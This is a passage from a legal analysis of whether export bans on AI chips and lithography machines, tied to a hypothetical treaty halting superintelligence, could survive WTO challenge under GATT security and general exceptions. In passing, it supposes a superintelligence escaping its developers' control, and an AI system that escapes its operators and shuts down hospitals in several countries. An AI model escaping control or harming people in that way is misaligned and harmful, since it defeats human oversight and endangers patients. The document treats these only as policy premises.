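Panel reports from August 2023 did not decide which definition is right. WTO's *United States* (2023) records that India and the United States had settled India's complaint about the metal tariffs. WTO's *China* (2023) concerns tariffs that China had imposed on American goods in response. The issue there was whether the American tariffs were safeguards, which are temporary barriers that WTO rules allow against a surge in imports and do not include a ban on chip exports. *The thin line between consistent with GATT Article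 XXI and pursuant to* (2023) explains that the steel panel had put the American tariffs outside the safeguard rules because the United States had adopted them as security measures, even though they failed as such.

### The suppliers' argument

The suppliers should find it fairly easy to name an essential security interest. The Russia panel's definition includes protecting a state's population from external threats, and the population's survival is the clearest example. Saudi Arabia described its interest only as protection from "the dangers of terrorism and extremism". Qatar argued that a dispute so far from war required a more precise description, but the panel in that case disagreed and called the requirement "not a particularly onerous one" (7.281). Under that approach, a supplier might need only to state briefly that it wanted to protect its people from a superintelligence that another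 country had built and could not control.

However, an interest in survival does not prove that there is an emergency in international relations. In the Hong Kong case, the United States focused on the threat to its own security, and the panel looked separately for the effect on international relations (7.323). The suppliers would also have to show that effect.

Their best argument is that a race to superintelligence turns a technical danger into a conflict between states. A government has reason to see a rival's programme as a threat if it expects the first superintelligence to give its owner overwhelming power, or to escape control and kill everyone. The rival has reason to see a demand to stop as an attempt to keep it weak. Each may then speed up its work, make threats or put its forces on alert. The middle-power draft already raises the possibility of treating dangerous AI research as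 equivalent to an armed attack. If governments began to act on that view, their relations would be close to breaking down, whether or not they were right about the technology.

The Hong Kong panel's refusal to review the causes of an emergency therefore helps the suppliers. Experts disagree about how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe, and a panel of three trade specialists is badly placed to decide. It would not have to, just as the Saudi panel did not have to decide whether Qatar supported terrorists. But by the same reasoning, the suppliers could convince the panel that the danger was real and still lose if governments were dealing with it calmly.

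If a panel applied the requirement of a military or public order interest, a government should be able to meet it without much difficulty. A government facing a hostile AI that could disable power stations or help someone make a biological weapon would need to defend its territory and keep order at home. Those needs are much closer to ordinary defence than the health of the steel industry.

### A danger from technology that lies in the future

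Both complainants would reply that the suppliers were describing a danger from machines, not an emergency in international relations. The Hong Kong panel said that an emergency must occur in international relations and "must directly concern those relations" (7.281). Governments can all fear a laboratory accident without being in conflict with each other. This reply is strong if the suppliers rely on the technology alone, but weaker if they can show that governments are in conflict over who may develop it. Weapons are also technology, and states have often come close to war over them.

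The complainants would also say that no superintelligence exists yet. They would argue that Article XXI covers action "taken in time of" an emergency, and that a danger that may arrive in five or ten years is not an emergency now. The suppliers should answer that the crisis between states is happening now, even if the feared event is in the future. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, nobody had fired the missiles that the United States wanted removed, but there was plainly an emergency in relations between the superpowers.

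The drafting history gives them some support. *If I were an Appellate Body* recounts that an American proposal of 1946 covered measures in time of war or "imminent threat of war". The American defence departments rejected those words as "unduly restrictive" and diplomatically risky, and the drafters moved to the vaguer "international emergency". They later added the reference to "relations" because some American officials feared that a purely economic emergency might otherwise qualify. The changes suggest that the drafters wanted governments to be able to prepare before a war began. They do not show that a government may act on any long-term risk, because the drafters were thinking about an approaching war.

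Duration is a harder problem, because a halt treaty might need to restrict chips for decades. The Hong Kong panel began with a dictionary definition of an emergency as something that arises unexpectedly and demands immediate action (7.279). The Saudi panel accepted a crisis that had continued for three years, and no ruling sets a limit. But after twenty years of stable restrictions, with embassies open and other trade flowing, the suppliers would struggle to describe their relations with anyone as close to collapse. Their defence would also weaken if the treaty calmed the race.

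### Country B

If the suppliers could show only that Country B was a rival building frontier AI, a panel that followed the Hong Kong ruling would probably find no emergency. Rivals often restrict sensitive exports to each other while maintaining diplomatic relations and trading heavily in other goods. A supplier that had recently licensed some advanced chips for Country B, as the United States has for China, would find it hard to argue that relations had nearly broken down.

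The outcome would be less certain under the Russia panel's definition. The suppliers could call the race a "heightened tension or crisis" and identify defence interests that arose from it, such as keeping a rival from gaining a decisive military advantage. Country B would answer that the race was ordinary competition between powers. The suppliers' case would be much stronger if Country B had rejected a demand to stop, threatened retaliation or moved its frontier research into military facilities.

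Once the suppliers had proved an emergency, they could easily meet the remaining tests. Country B needs advanced chips to build the systems that caused the crisis, so a ban on selling them is an obvious response. An embargo on food or clothing would be harder to connect to the race, although the Saudi panel accepted a policy of ending all contact as a plausible security measure in a severe crisis.

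Timing could still be a problem if the suppliers banned exports when the halt treaty took effect and relations with Country B collapsed only later. In the Saudi case, the emergency came before both measures. The panel also noted that the measures were continuing, which suggests that the security exception might cover an earlier ban from the moment the crisis begins. A cautious supplier would reissue its ban after the crisis began and state its reasons.

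### Country A

Country A could show that its embassies are open, its trade with the suppliers is normal and it cooperates with them in many fields. This would rule out an emergency between Country A and the suppliers under any of the four rulings. The suppliers would then have to rely on a wider emergency, which can be one between other states, and much would depend on how they defined it.

The suppliers could define the emergency narrowly, as a crisis with Country B. This would be easier to prove, and it would cover the risk that Country A might resell its chips to Country B or rent computing power to Country B's laboratories. It would not cover the suppliers' other fear, that Country A might one day start its own frontier programme. Such a programme would be dangerous, but it would not necessarily be connected to the quarrel with Country B.

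Alternatively, the suppliers could define the emergency as a worldwide race in which any state with enough chips might take part. That definition would cover a future programme in Country A. But they would then have to show that relations among states in general were near collapse, and Country A's friendly relations with all five suppliers would be evidence against that. The narrow definition is better for litigation, although it does not match the treaty's full purpose.

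Even on the narrow definition, Country A would argue that its case resembles Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute beoutQ. Country A has no part in the quarrel, just as the football organisations had none in the quarrel between Saudi Arabia and Qatar. It has no frontier AI programme, its data centres do civilian work, and the suppliers would sell it the same chips the day after it signed the treaty. Their refusal to sell before then therefore looks like pressure to sign.

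The suppliers have a good reply. Saudi Arabia lost on that measure because leaving pirates alone did nothing to keep Saudis and Qataris apart, whereas denying chips to Country A does keep those chips away from Country B. A data centre in Country A could also serve a laboratory in Country B over the internet, and Country A's government might not know what the customer was computing. The suppliers would say they are pressing Country A to sign because the treaty brings inspections, which would show whether this was happening. A panel would probably accept the link, since the test requires only that it be plausible.

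Country A could weaken this reply before bringing a case by offering to admit the treaty's inspectors to its data centres, bar customers from Country B and let the suppliers track every chip. A panel could not rule that these safeguards made the ban unnecessary, because Article XXI leaves the judgment of necessity to the suppliers. But if the suppliers refused the offer without a security reason, only Country A's failure to sign would be left to explain the ban. Their treatment of Taiwan would weaken their position further, since the test case counts Taiwan as a member for accepting inspections, although it has not signed. If the ban continued after Country A had offered the same commitments, the suppliers would find it much harder to connect the ban to a crisis with Country B.

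The amount of computing power matters too. A sale of thousands of chips could support someone else's frontier training run, but the ban in the test case also covers a single chip sold to a hospital or university. The suppliers would have to argue that small purchases add up and that they cannot monitor them in a non-party. This argument is plausible for AI chips that brokers can collect and resell, and for chipmaking machines, which could make chips for other countries for many years. It is less convincing for a few chips in a building that the supplier can visit.

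### Pandemics, climate change and cyberattacks

Pandemics and climate change, like superintelligence, could harm every state at once. If either could count as an emergency under Article XXI, the suppliers would have a useful analogy. But a panel has considered only one shared problem, global excess capacity, and found that it did not qualify.

Pandemics show why a shared danger is difficult to fit into the exception. They are sudden, deadly and cross borders, so they meet any ordinary definition of an emergency. In 2014 the UN Security Council called the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security. That would help a government invoking the exception, because the Hong Kong panel required less explanation the closer a situation was to war or a "comparable threat to international peace and security" (7.312). But many governments responded to Ebola by sending doctors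 and money, and their relations with the affected countries did not break down. A pandemic would come closer to the panel's test if one government hid an outbreak and others cut ties with it, or if states seized vaccines meant for each other.

Climate change is a weaker analogy for the suppliers. Its harms build up over decades, nearly every state contributes to them, and governments deal with them at regular conferences. A panel could say about those conferences what the steel panels said about the G20's work on excess capacity. Climate change could still cause an emergency indirectly. If two states came close to war over a shrinking river, for example, the emergency would be the threatened war.

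A major cyberattack fits the exception much better, if the victim can attribute it to a state. It has a victim and a perpetrator, and governments may respond by expelling diplomats, imposing sanctions or using force. If criminals with no government behind them carried out the same attack, it could do just as much damage but might bring the affected states closer together.

The risk that a laboratory accidentally loses control of a superintelligent system resembles a pandemic, and the slow growth of AI capabilities resembles climate change. A rival's deliberate attempt to gain a decisive advantage is closer to a cyberattack by a state. A panel is therefore more likely to recognise an emergency in the race for such an advantage than in the risk of an accident, even though the treaty's supporters may fear an accident most.

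Both IELP commentators think the panels have drawn the exception too narrowly. In the post on the steel cases, one objects that governments can cooperate on a problem and still need to take security measures against it. *If I were an Appellate Body* argues that governments no longer limit security to extreme situations, and that the breakdown test stops the exception from working as a safety valve. These are good reasons to reform the rule, and a halt treaty would be a strong example for the reformers. But the panels' answer also has merit. If every grave global problem were an emergency, a government could invoke one at any time to restrict almost any trade, and the condition in Article XXI(b)(iii) would limit very little.

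### Evidence that would strengthen the defence

The suppliers would have the burden of proof, but they could improve their chances before a dispute began. The Hong Kong panel required the defending state to identify which situation in Article XXI(b) it relied on (7.259). A coalition should identify the situation when it announces the ban, say when the emergency began and which states it involves, and publish the supporting facts. Each supplier would need its own record. For example, the Dutch government could rely on a crisis between the United States and Country B, but would have to explain how that crisis threatened the Netherlands.

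Official findings would help, but a supplier's own would not be enough. The United States had a presidential declaration of emergency over Hong Kong and two long Commerce Department reports on metals, and it lost both times. The Russia panel relied on UN General Assembly resolutions and other countries' sanctions. A General Assembly resolution describing the race to superintelligence as a threat to peace would be better evidence than a law passed in Washington, especially if states outside the treaty voted for it. Naming the conflict between particular states would make the resolution stronger still, because a general warning about AI could again look like cooperation.

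Visible damage to relations would be the strongest evidence under the Hong Kong test. The suppliers could point to recalled ambassadors, suspended agreements, military alerts or the end of scientific cooperation with Country B. Their case would be stronger if Country B or other governments had taken some of these steps, since Country B could otherwise accuse the suppliers of manufacturing the emergency. A coalition should not damage relations just to win a trade case, and it may have good reasons to keep talking to Country B. If it preserves relations for those reasons, it would have to accept a weaker defence under Article XXI(b)(iii).

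A serious incident could change the position quickly. If an AI system from a laboratory in Country B escaped its operators and shut down hospitals in several supplier countries, and Country B refused to stop the project, the danger would no longer be hypothetical and the governments would be in open conflict over it. If Country B instead apologised, shared its data and helped to repair the damage, the same accident might produce no emergency in international relations. The most useful fact for the case against Country A would be where the system had been running. If Country B's laboratory had rented the computing power from a civilian data centre in a friendly country outside the treaty, the suppliers could show a panel exactly why they had stopped selling chips to such countries.

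## Whether AI chips count as military supplies

Suppliers that cannot prove an emergency could turn to Article XXI(b)(ii), which does not require one. It lets a government restrict trade in weapons and trade that supplies armed forces with other goods. The suppliers could probably use it to refuse AI chips to military-linked buyers in Country B. They would struggle to use it against Country A, because a government's decision not to sign a halt treaty is weak evidence that its companies are buying chips for an army.

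The subparagraph has two clauses. The arms clause covers "traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war". Only the nature of the goods matters here, so a government may refuse to sell rifles to anyone. The military supply clause covers trade in "other goods and materials" carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". This clause depends on the purpose of the sale, so a government may refuse to sell even flour if it is meant for an army.

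No panel has applied either clause, although Ikeda, in *A Proposed Interpretation of GATT Article XXI (b) (ii)*, thinks most countries base their export controls on them. The Hong Kong panel did observe, however, that subparagraphs (i) and (ii) refer to areas of activity and, unlike the provision on war and emergency, do not specify how grave a situation must be. Jaffe infers that a panel would examine a defence under (ii) less closely than one under the emergency provision, and thinks the United States would have a better chance of defending its chip controls under (ii).

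### What counts as an implement of war

Ikeda defines implements of war as goods designed for war or used mainly in war. A looser definition would include a soldier's shoes and leave the military supply clause with nothing to cover. Under Ikeda's definition, a chip built to a military specification would fall under the arms clause, but a powerful chip sold mainly to businesses would not.

*The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024) agrees that the two clauses cover different goods, but finds no rule about military specifications in the text. It notes that a 1925 convention on the arms trade used "implements of war" for items "exclusively designed and intended for land, sea or aerial warfare". NVIDIA designed the H100 for data centres, so it is not an implement of war under either approach.

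A lithography machine is a slightly harder case. Svetlicinii and Su leave open whether the arms clause covers materials and technology used to make weapons. They also mention a concern, raised in the American government's internal deliberations, that such narrow terms ignored the possibility of "some new technology" for war. But a machine that prints circuits for missiles can also print them for phones, so the suppliers would do better to rely on the military supply clause for both chips and lithography machines.

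### Australia's iron ore

The words "directly or indirectly" come from a discussion in August 1947. Before the Second World War, Australia had banned exports of iron ore to Japan because it believed Japan would use the ore for military purposes. The ore would have gone first to ordinary smelting works, and the Australian delegate doubted that these were military establishments. Australia therefore proposed a new exception for export bans on natural resources that a government considered necessary to its "long term plans for defence or security".

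The American delegate objected that a government could restrict "almost anything in the world" on that ground, and Canada and Norway shared the concern. The governments instead added "directly or indirectly" to the military supply clause. The American delegate explained that the clause covered a sale if the exporting country was satisfied that the sale's purpose was to supply a military "immediately or ultimately".

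This history helps the suppliers because chips can pass through a civilian company or data centre and still count as military supplies. But a supplier that refused to export chips because Country A might build a dangerous AI system in ten years would be relying on the kind of long-term plan that the drafters declined to include.

Ikeda adds that iron was used far more for military purposes then than it is now. Under Japan's steel plan of 1939, the army and navy needed about 1.43 million tons and civilian users about 1.27 million. In the United States in 2010, defence took only 3% of the steel supply. The drafters' willingness to cover iron ore in the 1930s is therefore weak support for covering any material that armies happen to use.

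The text does not define "military establishment". Svetlicinii and Su suggest a broad meaning, because a 1947 American law used the name National Military Establishment for a body that included a munitions board and a research and development board as well as the armed services. On that view, a defence ministry's AI laboratory would qualify. A private AI company would not, but selling it chips could still count as indirect supply if it was buying them to serve the armed forces. The French text refers to armed forces, which may be narrower.

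### Czechoslovakia's complaint

Czechoslovakia's 1949 complaint about American export licensing was partly about the military supply clause. An American official had described the controls as covering goods that would contribute to "military potential". The head of the Czechoslovak delegation replied that practically everything might be "a possible element of war potential", and that controls on this basis would uproot much of peacetime industry and narrow important research. He pointed out that the GATT referred only to military establishments, which were "something entirely different".

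According to GATT's summary of the dispute, the United States told the other governments that its controls were selective because goods unlikely to have a military use needed no licence. For other goods, officials looked at the type of product, the stated use and the named buyer. One applicant declared that some ball bearings were for making agricultural machinery, but American experts examined their size, type and precision and concluded that they were for aircraft or other military equipment.

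The governments took up the complaint at Annecy on 8 June, according to the GATT Contracting Parties' *Summary Record of the Twenty-Second Meeting* (1949). The chairman asked them to consider whether the United States had defended its actions under the general and security exceptions. They rejected a proposal for a working party to investigate, then voted 17 to 1 against Czechoslovakia.

The WTO's founding agreement directs the organisation to be guided by decisions that governments took under the old GATT, so a panel could not simply ignore this one. But the panel would learn little from it about AI chips, because the governments gave no reasons and did not identify which part of Article XXI they were applying. Pakistan's delegate expressed trust in the United States rather than interpreting the exception. The delegate reasoned, as Jaffe recounts, that a pioneer of the agreement would not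 have seen fit to violate an article as fundamental as the most-favoured-nation rule.

The Cold War also makes the vote less useful as a precedent. Britain, which supported the American position, was receiving Marshall Plan aid. Two years later the governments approved an American declaration suspending GATT obligations between the United States and Czechoslovakia. A telegram, the US State Department's *The United States (GATT) Delegation to the Secretary of State* (1951), records 24 votes in favour, 4 abstentions and Czechoslovakia against. Czechoslovakia called the decision illegal.

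The American defence is more instructive than the vote because the United States justified its refusals by examining the goods and their likely users. If the five suppliers cited the case, Country A would ask what they found when they examined its orders.

### Two tests for dual-use goods

Ikeda first interprets "relating to", based on the Appellate Body's conservation rulings, as requiring an export control to aim primarily at trade that supplies a military. A panel would start from the government's assessment when it imposed the control, but would check that assessment against how the control works.

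The main check is how likely the restricted goods are to reach a military. Ikeda imagines a government that bans exports of an endangered turtle. If customs officers cannot tell it apart from a common turtle, the government may have to ban both. But if traders normally export 100,000 common turtles for every endangered one, a panel should doubt that protecting the endangered turtle was the real aim. A ban on AI chips raises the same doubt if nearly all the sales it stops are civilian.

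Two other considerations would let a government act on a lower likelihood. One is the military sensitivity of the goods, which depends on how much they could add to military power and how few civilian uses they have. Ikeda gives a high-level supercomputer as a possible example of an item so sensitive that even a small risk could justify a ban. The other is military tension involving the country that imposes the control, even if that tension falls short of an emergency. Ikeda would not accept a measure that simply aimed to damage a rival's economy, even if the damage would eventually weaken the rival's army.

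Svetlicinii and Su propose a two-stage "purpose test". When a government puts a product on a control list, it need only show that the product has a possible military use. When it refuses a licence, it must show that it had reason at the time to believe the particular shipment was likely to supply a military, directly or indirectly. It cannot justify the refusal with evidence it finds later.

Svetlicinii and Su's test requires more evidence about each sale than Ikeda's, but they doubt that panels could enforce it strictly. Buyers hide military purchases, and Article XXI(a) lets governments withhold intelligence about them. A panel might therefore accept proof that a military could use a product instead of proof that it would. Svetlicinii and Su think this invites abuse, because more and more goods have some military use.

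### The tests applied to chips and lithography machines

Under Ikeda's test, the results would probably be as follows:

| Sale | Likelihood of reaching a military | Sensitivity | Tension | Does the military supply clause apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips to a military contractor in Country B | High | High | Yes | Yes |
| AI chips to an ordinary business in Country B | Low, unless it resells them | High, but with many civilian uses | Yes | Uncertain |
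| Lithography machine to a chip factory in Country B | Depends on the factory's customers | High, but with many civilian uses | Yes | Probably, if the factory supplies the military |
| AI chips to a civilian data centre in Country A | Low | High, but with many civilian uses | Only with Country B | Probably not |
| Lithography machine to a chip factory in Country A | Low at first, harder to predict later | High, but with many civilian uses | Only with Country B | Probably not |

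The suppliers' best evidence against Country B would be records of its armed forces obtaining such chips. Jaffe cites a January 2024 Reuters report that the Chinese military had acquired NVIDIA chips despite the American ban, and thinks this would likely bring even commercial chips within the military supply clause. Svetlicinii and Su describe Chinese plans that encourage private companies to supply the army directly and share laboratories with it. A similar policy in Country B would also help the suppliers, because they could more plausibly treat its technology companies as possible military suppliers.

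That would still not cover every buyer. One of Ikeda's examples is a refusal to sell chips for a local Netflix data centre because the official in charge hates Netflix. Such a refusal probably has nothing to do with military supply. The suppliers would have a better reason than that official, and the tension with Country B would help their case, but a panel could still find a ban on all civilian buyers too broad.

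The suppliers' public statements could also weaken their case. A halt coalition would want to stop Country B's frontier laboratory even if it were a private company with no military customers, because the laboratory might lose control of a superintelligence it created. Svetlicinii and Su point out that AI risks such as threats to cybersecurity fall outside Article XXI(b)(ii) unless a military is using the technology. If the coalition announced its ban with warnings about loss of control and mentioned Country B's armed forces only after a complaint, a panel might conclude that the ban was not aimed at military supply.

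Country B could also accuse the suppliers of protecting their lead in technology. Denying an army advanced chips fits the military supply clause, but holding back a rival's industry does not. Kondrashov's *Between Law and Politics* cites a US government page that lists promoting "continued US strategic technology leadership" among the goals of export control.

The iron ore discussion is the closest guide for a lithography machine. The machine would stay in the factory, but the factory could use it to make chips and sell them to the military, much as Japanese smelters turned ore into metal for weapons. Australia worried about factories that worked only partly for the military, so a factory with some civilian customers could still be covered. The suppliers would need evidence that Country B's factory had military customers or was likely to get them. They would have more trouble with a factory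 that made chips only for cars and household appliances.

Country A's data centres are much like the Netflix example, and the country has no military tension with the suppliers. The suppliers would have to argue that Country A's companies might resell chips or rent computing power to Country B's military. This would be indirect supply, and evidence that a particular broker had done it before would justify refusing to sell to that broker. But a total ban would also stop sales to hospitals, banks and universities, for which the suppliers would have no such evidence.

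A lithography machine would pose a longer-lasting risk, because the factory's customers could change. But predicting that a friendly country's factory may one day serve a hostile army is close to the long-term planning that the drafters rejected. The suppliers would have a stronger case if the factory already sold chips to companies supplying Country B's forces.

The suppliers' best chance against Country A is for the panel to apply the weak standard of proof that worries Svetlicinii and Su. If the panel accepted military potential as sufficient, an AI chip would easily qualify as a military supply. But military potential justifies only putting chips on a control list, which is the first stage of the purpose test. The test case has no second stage, because officials refuse every sale to a non-party without considering who is buying.

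### Why a treaty signature is a poor test of military use

Many existing controls fit the military supply clause well. The United States keeps a Military End User List of foreign organisations whose purchases it believes pose an unacceptable risk of military use in China, Russia or Venezuela. In October 2023, according to Svetlicinii and Su, it restricted exports to 42 Chinese companies that it accused of supplying American-origin chips to Russia's defence sector. A panel might find it hard to check the accusation, but if the accusation is true, the clause covers this kind of trade.

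Under the membership condition, suppliers would ask whether the buyer's government had signed the halt treaty. A signature does not change what the chip can do or who will use it. If Country A signed on Monday, a hospital there could buy chips on Tuesday that it could not buy on Sunday. Inspections might later confirm that the hospital was using them for medicine, but that would have been equally true before Country A signed.

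The condition would also let chips go to armed forces, because the halt treaty forbids work towards superintelligence but does not stop its parties' militaries from using AI chips for permitted purposes. A supplier could sell to the army of a treaty party while refusing a university in Country A. Ikeda thinks Article XXI(b)(ii) allows governments to favour their allies in military trade. That would excuse the sale to the army but not the refusal to sell to the university.

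The suppliers could answer that frontier AI is a military capability. A model trained for commercial purposes might be able to find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks, plan operations or control drones, and a government could hand it to its armed forces within hours. On this view, a large data centre can serve military purposes whoever owns it, so a supplier learns little about the danger from whether a buyer is military or civilian.

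The suppliers could also argue that treaty membership brings the information they need. Officials in 1949 could learn a good deal about a ball bearing's likely use from its specification, but identical AI chips can run a hospital's software or train a military system, and only inspecting the data centre would show which. The purpose test requires governments to investigate before they refuse a sale, and the suppliers could say they cannot investigate in a country that has not accepted inspections.

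This argument is strongest for orders large enough to train a frontier model. A panel might accept that such a cluster is as sensitive as Ikeda's supercomputer and allow the suppliers to act on a small risk of military use. The comparison fails for a hospital's few chips. The argument also comes close to the idea of war potential that Czechoslovakia objected to. Electricity, steel and engineers can all serve an army at short notice, and if that possibility were enough to show a military purpose, the requirement would exclude very little.

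The point about inspections would no longer be persuasive if Country A admitted inspectors without signing the treaty and they found only civilian work. Those findings would hurt the suppliers' case more under the military supply clause than under the emergency provision, because a panel would decide for itself whether the sales were for military supply, and the findings would bear directly on that question.

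A licensing rule could make better use of the argument. Suppliers could refuse large orders when they could not establish who would use the chips, and could accept treaty inspections as one way to establish this. Country A's companies would then have a chance to prove their case, and any refusal would at least be based on the use of the goods.

### Why nuclear materials are different

Supporters of a halt often compare AI chips to uranium, and MIRI cites the nuclear treaties as precedents. But trade law treats the two differently, because the GATT has a separate provision for nuclear trade. Article XXI(b)(i) covers action relating to "fissionable materials or the materials from which they are derived" and does not require the buyer to be military. A government that considers it necessary for its security can therefore refuse uranium to a civilian power station in a friendly country, or demand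 inspections first, as nuclear suppliers do.

The provision applies even where the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require a control. Kondrashov explains that the treaty expressly forbids the five recognised nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons but places no equivalent duty on its other members. Those members restrict nuclear exports anyway. In a WTO dispute, they could rely on the nature of the material without having to show that the treaty obliged them to refuse the sale.

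Article XXI(b)(i) has limits. A control on centrifuges clearly relates to fissionable materials, even though a centrifuge isn't one, because centrifuges enrich uranium. The connection is weaker for a metal alloy with hundreds of ordinary uses. Kondrashov notes that many dual-use goods are usually harmless and that the American control list includes computer processors and laboratory equipment. For goods like these, even a government worried about nuclear weapons might have to show something about the buyer.

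No provision names chips the way one names fissionable materials. The suppliers could argue that old terms should be read to cover new dangers, and a panel might well accept that an AI-controlled weapon is a modern "implement of war". It could less easily read chips into the provision on fissionable materials, however apt the comparison with uranium might be. The suppliers' closest case under that provision would be a refusal to sell chips to a laboratory that designs nuclear warheads, but there they could more simply rely on the military supply clause.

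## The general exceptions and treaties that restrict trade with non-parties

Article XXI does not easily cover a danger that could come from a civilian data centre in a friendly country. The general exceptions in Article XX fit a halt coalition's concern better, because they cover measures to protect human life and do not require an emergency or a military buyer. However, a panel decides for itself whether the measure is necessary and whether it discriminates unfairly between countries. A ban on every non-party would probably fail that review in Country A's case. It would have a good chance of passing if states outside the treaty could buy chips by accepting the same limits and inspections, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer allows for the chemicals it controls.

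### How Article XX works

Article XX lists ten aims, (a) to (j), and a government relying on it must pass a two-stage test. It must first show that its measure pursues a listed aim and has the required link to that aim. Measures to protect public morals (a) or life and health (b) must be "necessary". Measures under (g) need only be ones "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, but the government must also restrict production or consumption at home.

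The second stage applies the article's opening clause, which lawyers call the chapeau. A government may not apply its measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or to a disguised restriction on trade. The first American draft of 1946 lacked this clause, which Britain proposed to prevent abuse. The WTO Appellate Body traced this history in US – Shrimp (1998), the leading case on Article XX. It held that panels must take the two stages in order, because they can hardly tell whether a government is abusing an exception until they know which one it is using.

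Two of the listed aims that seem relevant to a halt treaty would not help. Paragraph (g) concerns natural resources, which AI chips are not. Paragraph (d) covers measures that secure compliance with "laws or regulations", but in Mexico – Soft Drinks (2006) the Appellate Body limited those words to the defending government's own legal system. The suppliers therefore could not use it to make Country A comply with an international agreement, least of all one it had not signed.

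### Protecting human life

Under paragraph (b), the suppliers would argue they want to stop anyone from building a superintelligence that could kill their populations. They would need evidence of a real risk, but not a scientific consensus. In EC – Asbestos (2001), where Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos, the Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion. Asbestos was a much easier case, though, because doctors had already seen many of its victims. Nobody has observed a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, and a panel might ask for more than experts' predictions.

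The Appellate Body set out the necessity test in Brazil – Retreaded Tyres (2007). A panel weighs the importance of the aim, the measure's contribution to it and the harm to trade, then compares the measure with any alternatives the complainant proposes. An alternative defeats the defence only if it is reasonably available, restricts trade less and gives the same protection. The defending government chooses how much protection it wants. France, for example, wanted to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, so it did not have to accept "controlled use", which would have left some risk.

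No aim is more important than a population's survival. Banning chip exports to Country B would contribute a good deal to that aim, because the country needs chips to build the systems that the suppliers fear. The suppliers would not have to quantify the contribution. Brazil could not say how many illnesses its ban on retreaded tyres would prevent, but the Appellate Body accepted its reasoning that fewer waste tyres meant fewer breeding places for mosquitoes and fewer toxic fires. The contribution would be smaller if China stayed outside the treaty and sold its own AI chips to any buyer.

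The alternatives would cause the suppliers more trouble, especially in Country A's case:

| Country A's proposal | The suppliers' reply | Would it defeat the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow small sales to hospitals and universities | Brokers could combine small purchases into a cluster | Possibly, if the suppliers could keep track of buyers |
| Track where each chip is | Location does not show what a chip is computing | No |
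| License each sale by buyer and use | A buyer can change its plans after delivery | Probably not for large clusters |
| Forbid frontier training by law and admit the treaty's inspectors | Country A could end the arrangement later | Probably |

The reply to the last proposal is weak because parties can withdraw from a treaty too. The suppliers could ask Country A to accept the same notice period and penalties that bind parties. If it agreed, signing the treaty would add little protection. The suppliers also could not insist on eliminating all risk if their treaty, like MIRI's draft, left members' small clusters unmonitored.

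The result changes if Country A refuses inspections. It would then be asking for large numbers of chips without offering a way to check how they are used, and none of its other proposals would fully solve that problem. The suppliers could reasonably argue that refusing large orders was necessary.

### Dangers that arise abroad

Paragraph (b) does not say that a government may protect life only on its own territory, but Country A might object that such a limit applies. Two GATT panels disagreed on this question when they reviewed a United States ban on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins. The 1991 panel read the paragraph as covering only life within the importing country's jurisdiction. The 1994 panel rejected that limit, but it held that a measure was not "necessary" if it worked only by forcing other governments to change their policies. Governments adopted neither report.

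In US – Shrimp, the WTO Appellate Body did not decide whether the general exceptions have a territorial limit. It found a "sufficient nexus" between the United States and the endangered sea turtles because the turtles' migration routes included American waters. A halt coalition should be able to show a stronger connection, because the people in danger would include the suppliers' own populations, even though the data centre would be abroad.

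The 1994 panel's point about forcing policy changes is a bigger problem for a coalition that describes chips as an incentive to sign. The suppliers could answer that their ban also works directly, because a laboratory without chips cannot train a frontier model whether or not its government changes its policy.

### Public morals

Paragraph (a) would let the suppliers argue that their societies consider it wrong to help build a superintelligence that nobody can control. Panels define public morals as a community's standards of right and wrong and give governments considerable freedom to say what those standards are. In EC – Seal Products (2014), the European Union succeeded at this first stage by invoking public concern about the cruelty of seal hunting. The suppliers could cite opinion polls, laws against superintelligence and the treaty itself, but each supplier would need evidence of moral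 views in its own society.

The connection between those views and the ban is less convincing. People who object to building superintelligence do not necessarily object to selling chips to a hospital in Country A. The United States defended its tariffs on Chinese goods as a response to theft and other conduct that Americans considered wrong. In 2020, a WTO panel accepted that such standards could count as public morals, but found that the United States had not adequately explained how the tariffs protected them. Country A would make the same objection to a ban that covered buyers with no part in frontier AI.

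The European Union also lost the seal case at the second stage, which requires a government to treat countries fairly even when its aim is moral. The EU's exception for Inuit hunters in practice benefited Greenland much more than Canada, and the EU had not made comparable efforts to help Canadian Inuit use it.

### US – Shrimp

Sea turtles drown in the nets of shrimp trawlers. In 1987 the United States issued regulations requiring its own trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which are grids with an escape hatch that lets most turtles out. In 1989 Congress passed a law, known as Section 609, that banned imports of shrimp caught with methods that could harm turtles. The law exempted countries if the United States certified that their fishing posed no threat to turtles or that their rules for protecting turtles were comparable to the American ones. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand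 challenged the ban at the WTO.

The panel found that a government could never justify making access to its market depend on the exporting country's policies. The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding. It reasoned that such conditions may be common among the measures that Article XX permits, and that ruling them out in advance would make most of the exceptions useless. This reasoning is very helpful to a halt coalition, because Article XX can still excuse a condition about another government's policy even though the condition breaches Article I, as Belgium's family allowance levy did.

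The United States passed the first stage under paragraph (g). The Appellate Body read "exhaustible natural resources" in light of modern environmental concerns to include living species. It also found the ban closely connected to saving turtles, partly because the ban exempted farmed shrimp, shrimp from waters without turtles and shrimp caught by traditional methods, even from uncertified countries. American trawlers had to follow the same rules.

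A halt coalition could match the last point, because its members would also give up their own work towards superintelligence. But the ban in the test case has no exemptions for harmless sales, so it is close to the "simple, blanket prohibition" that the Appellate Body said Section 609 was not.

The United States failed the second stage because of the way it applied the law:

- **Rigid standards.** Officials certified only countries with essentially the same programme as the American one, and ignored local conditions and other ways of protecting turtles.
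- **Exclusion of harmless shrimp.** The United States refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if the trawlers had used approved devices.
- **Uneven negotiation.** It concluded a turtle treaty with five countries in the Americas, but made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four complainants before it banned their shrimp.
- **Uneven help.** Fourteen countries in the Caribbean region had three years to adopt the devices and received more technical assistance. Other countries had four months.
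- **Unfair procedure.** Applicants had no formal chance to answer objections and received no written reasons.

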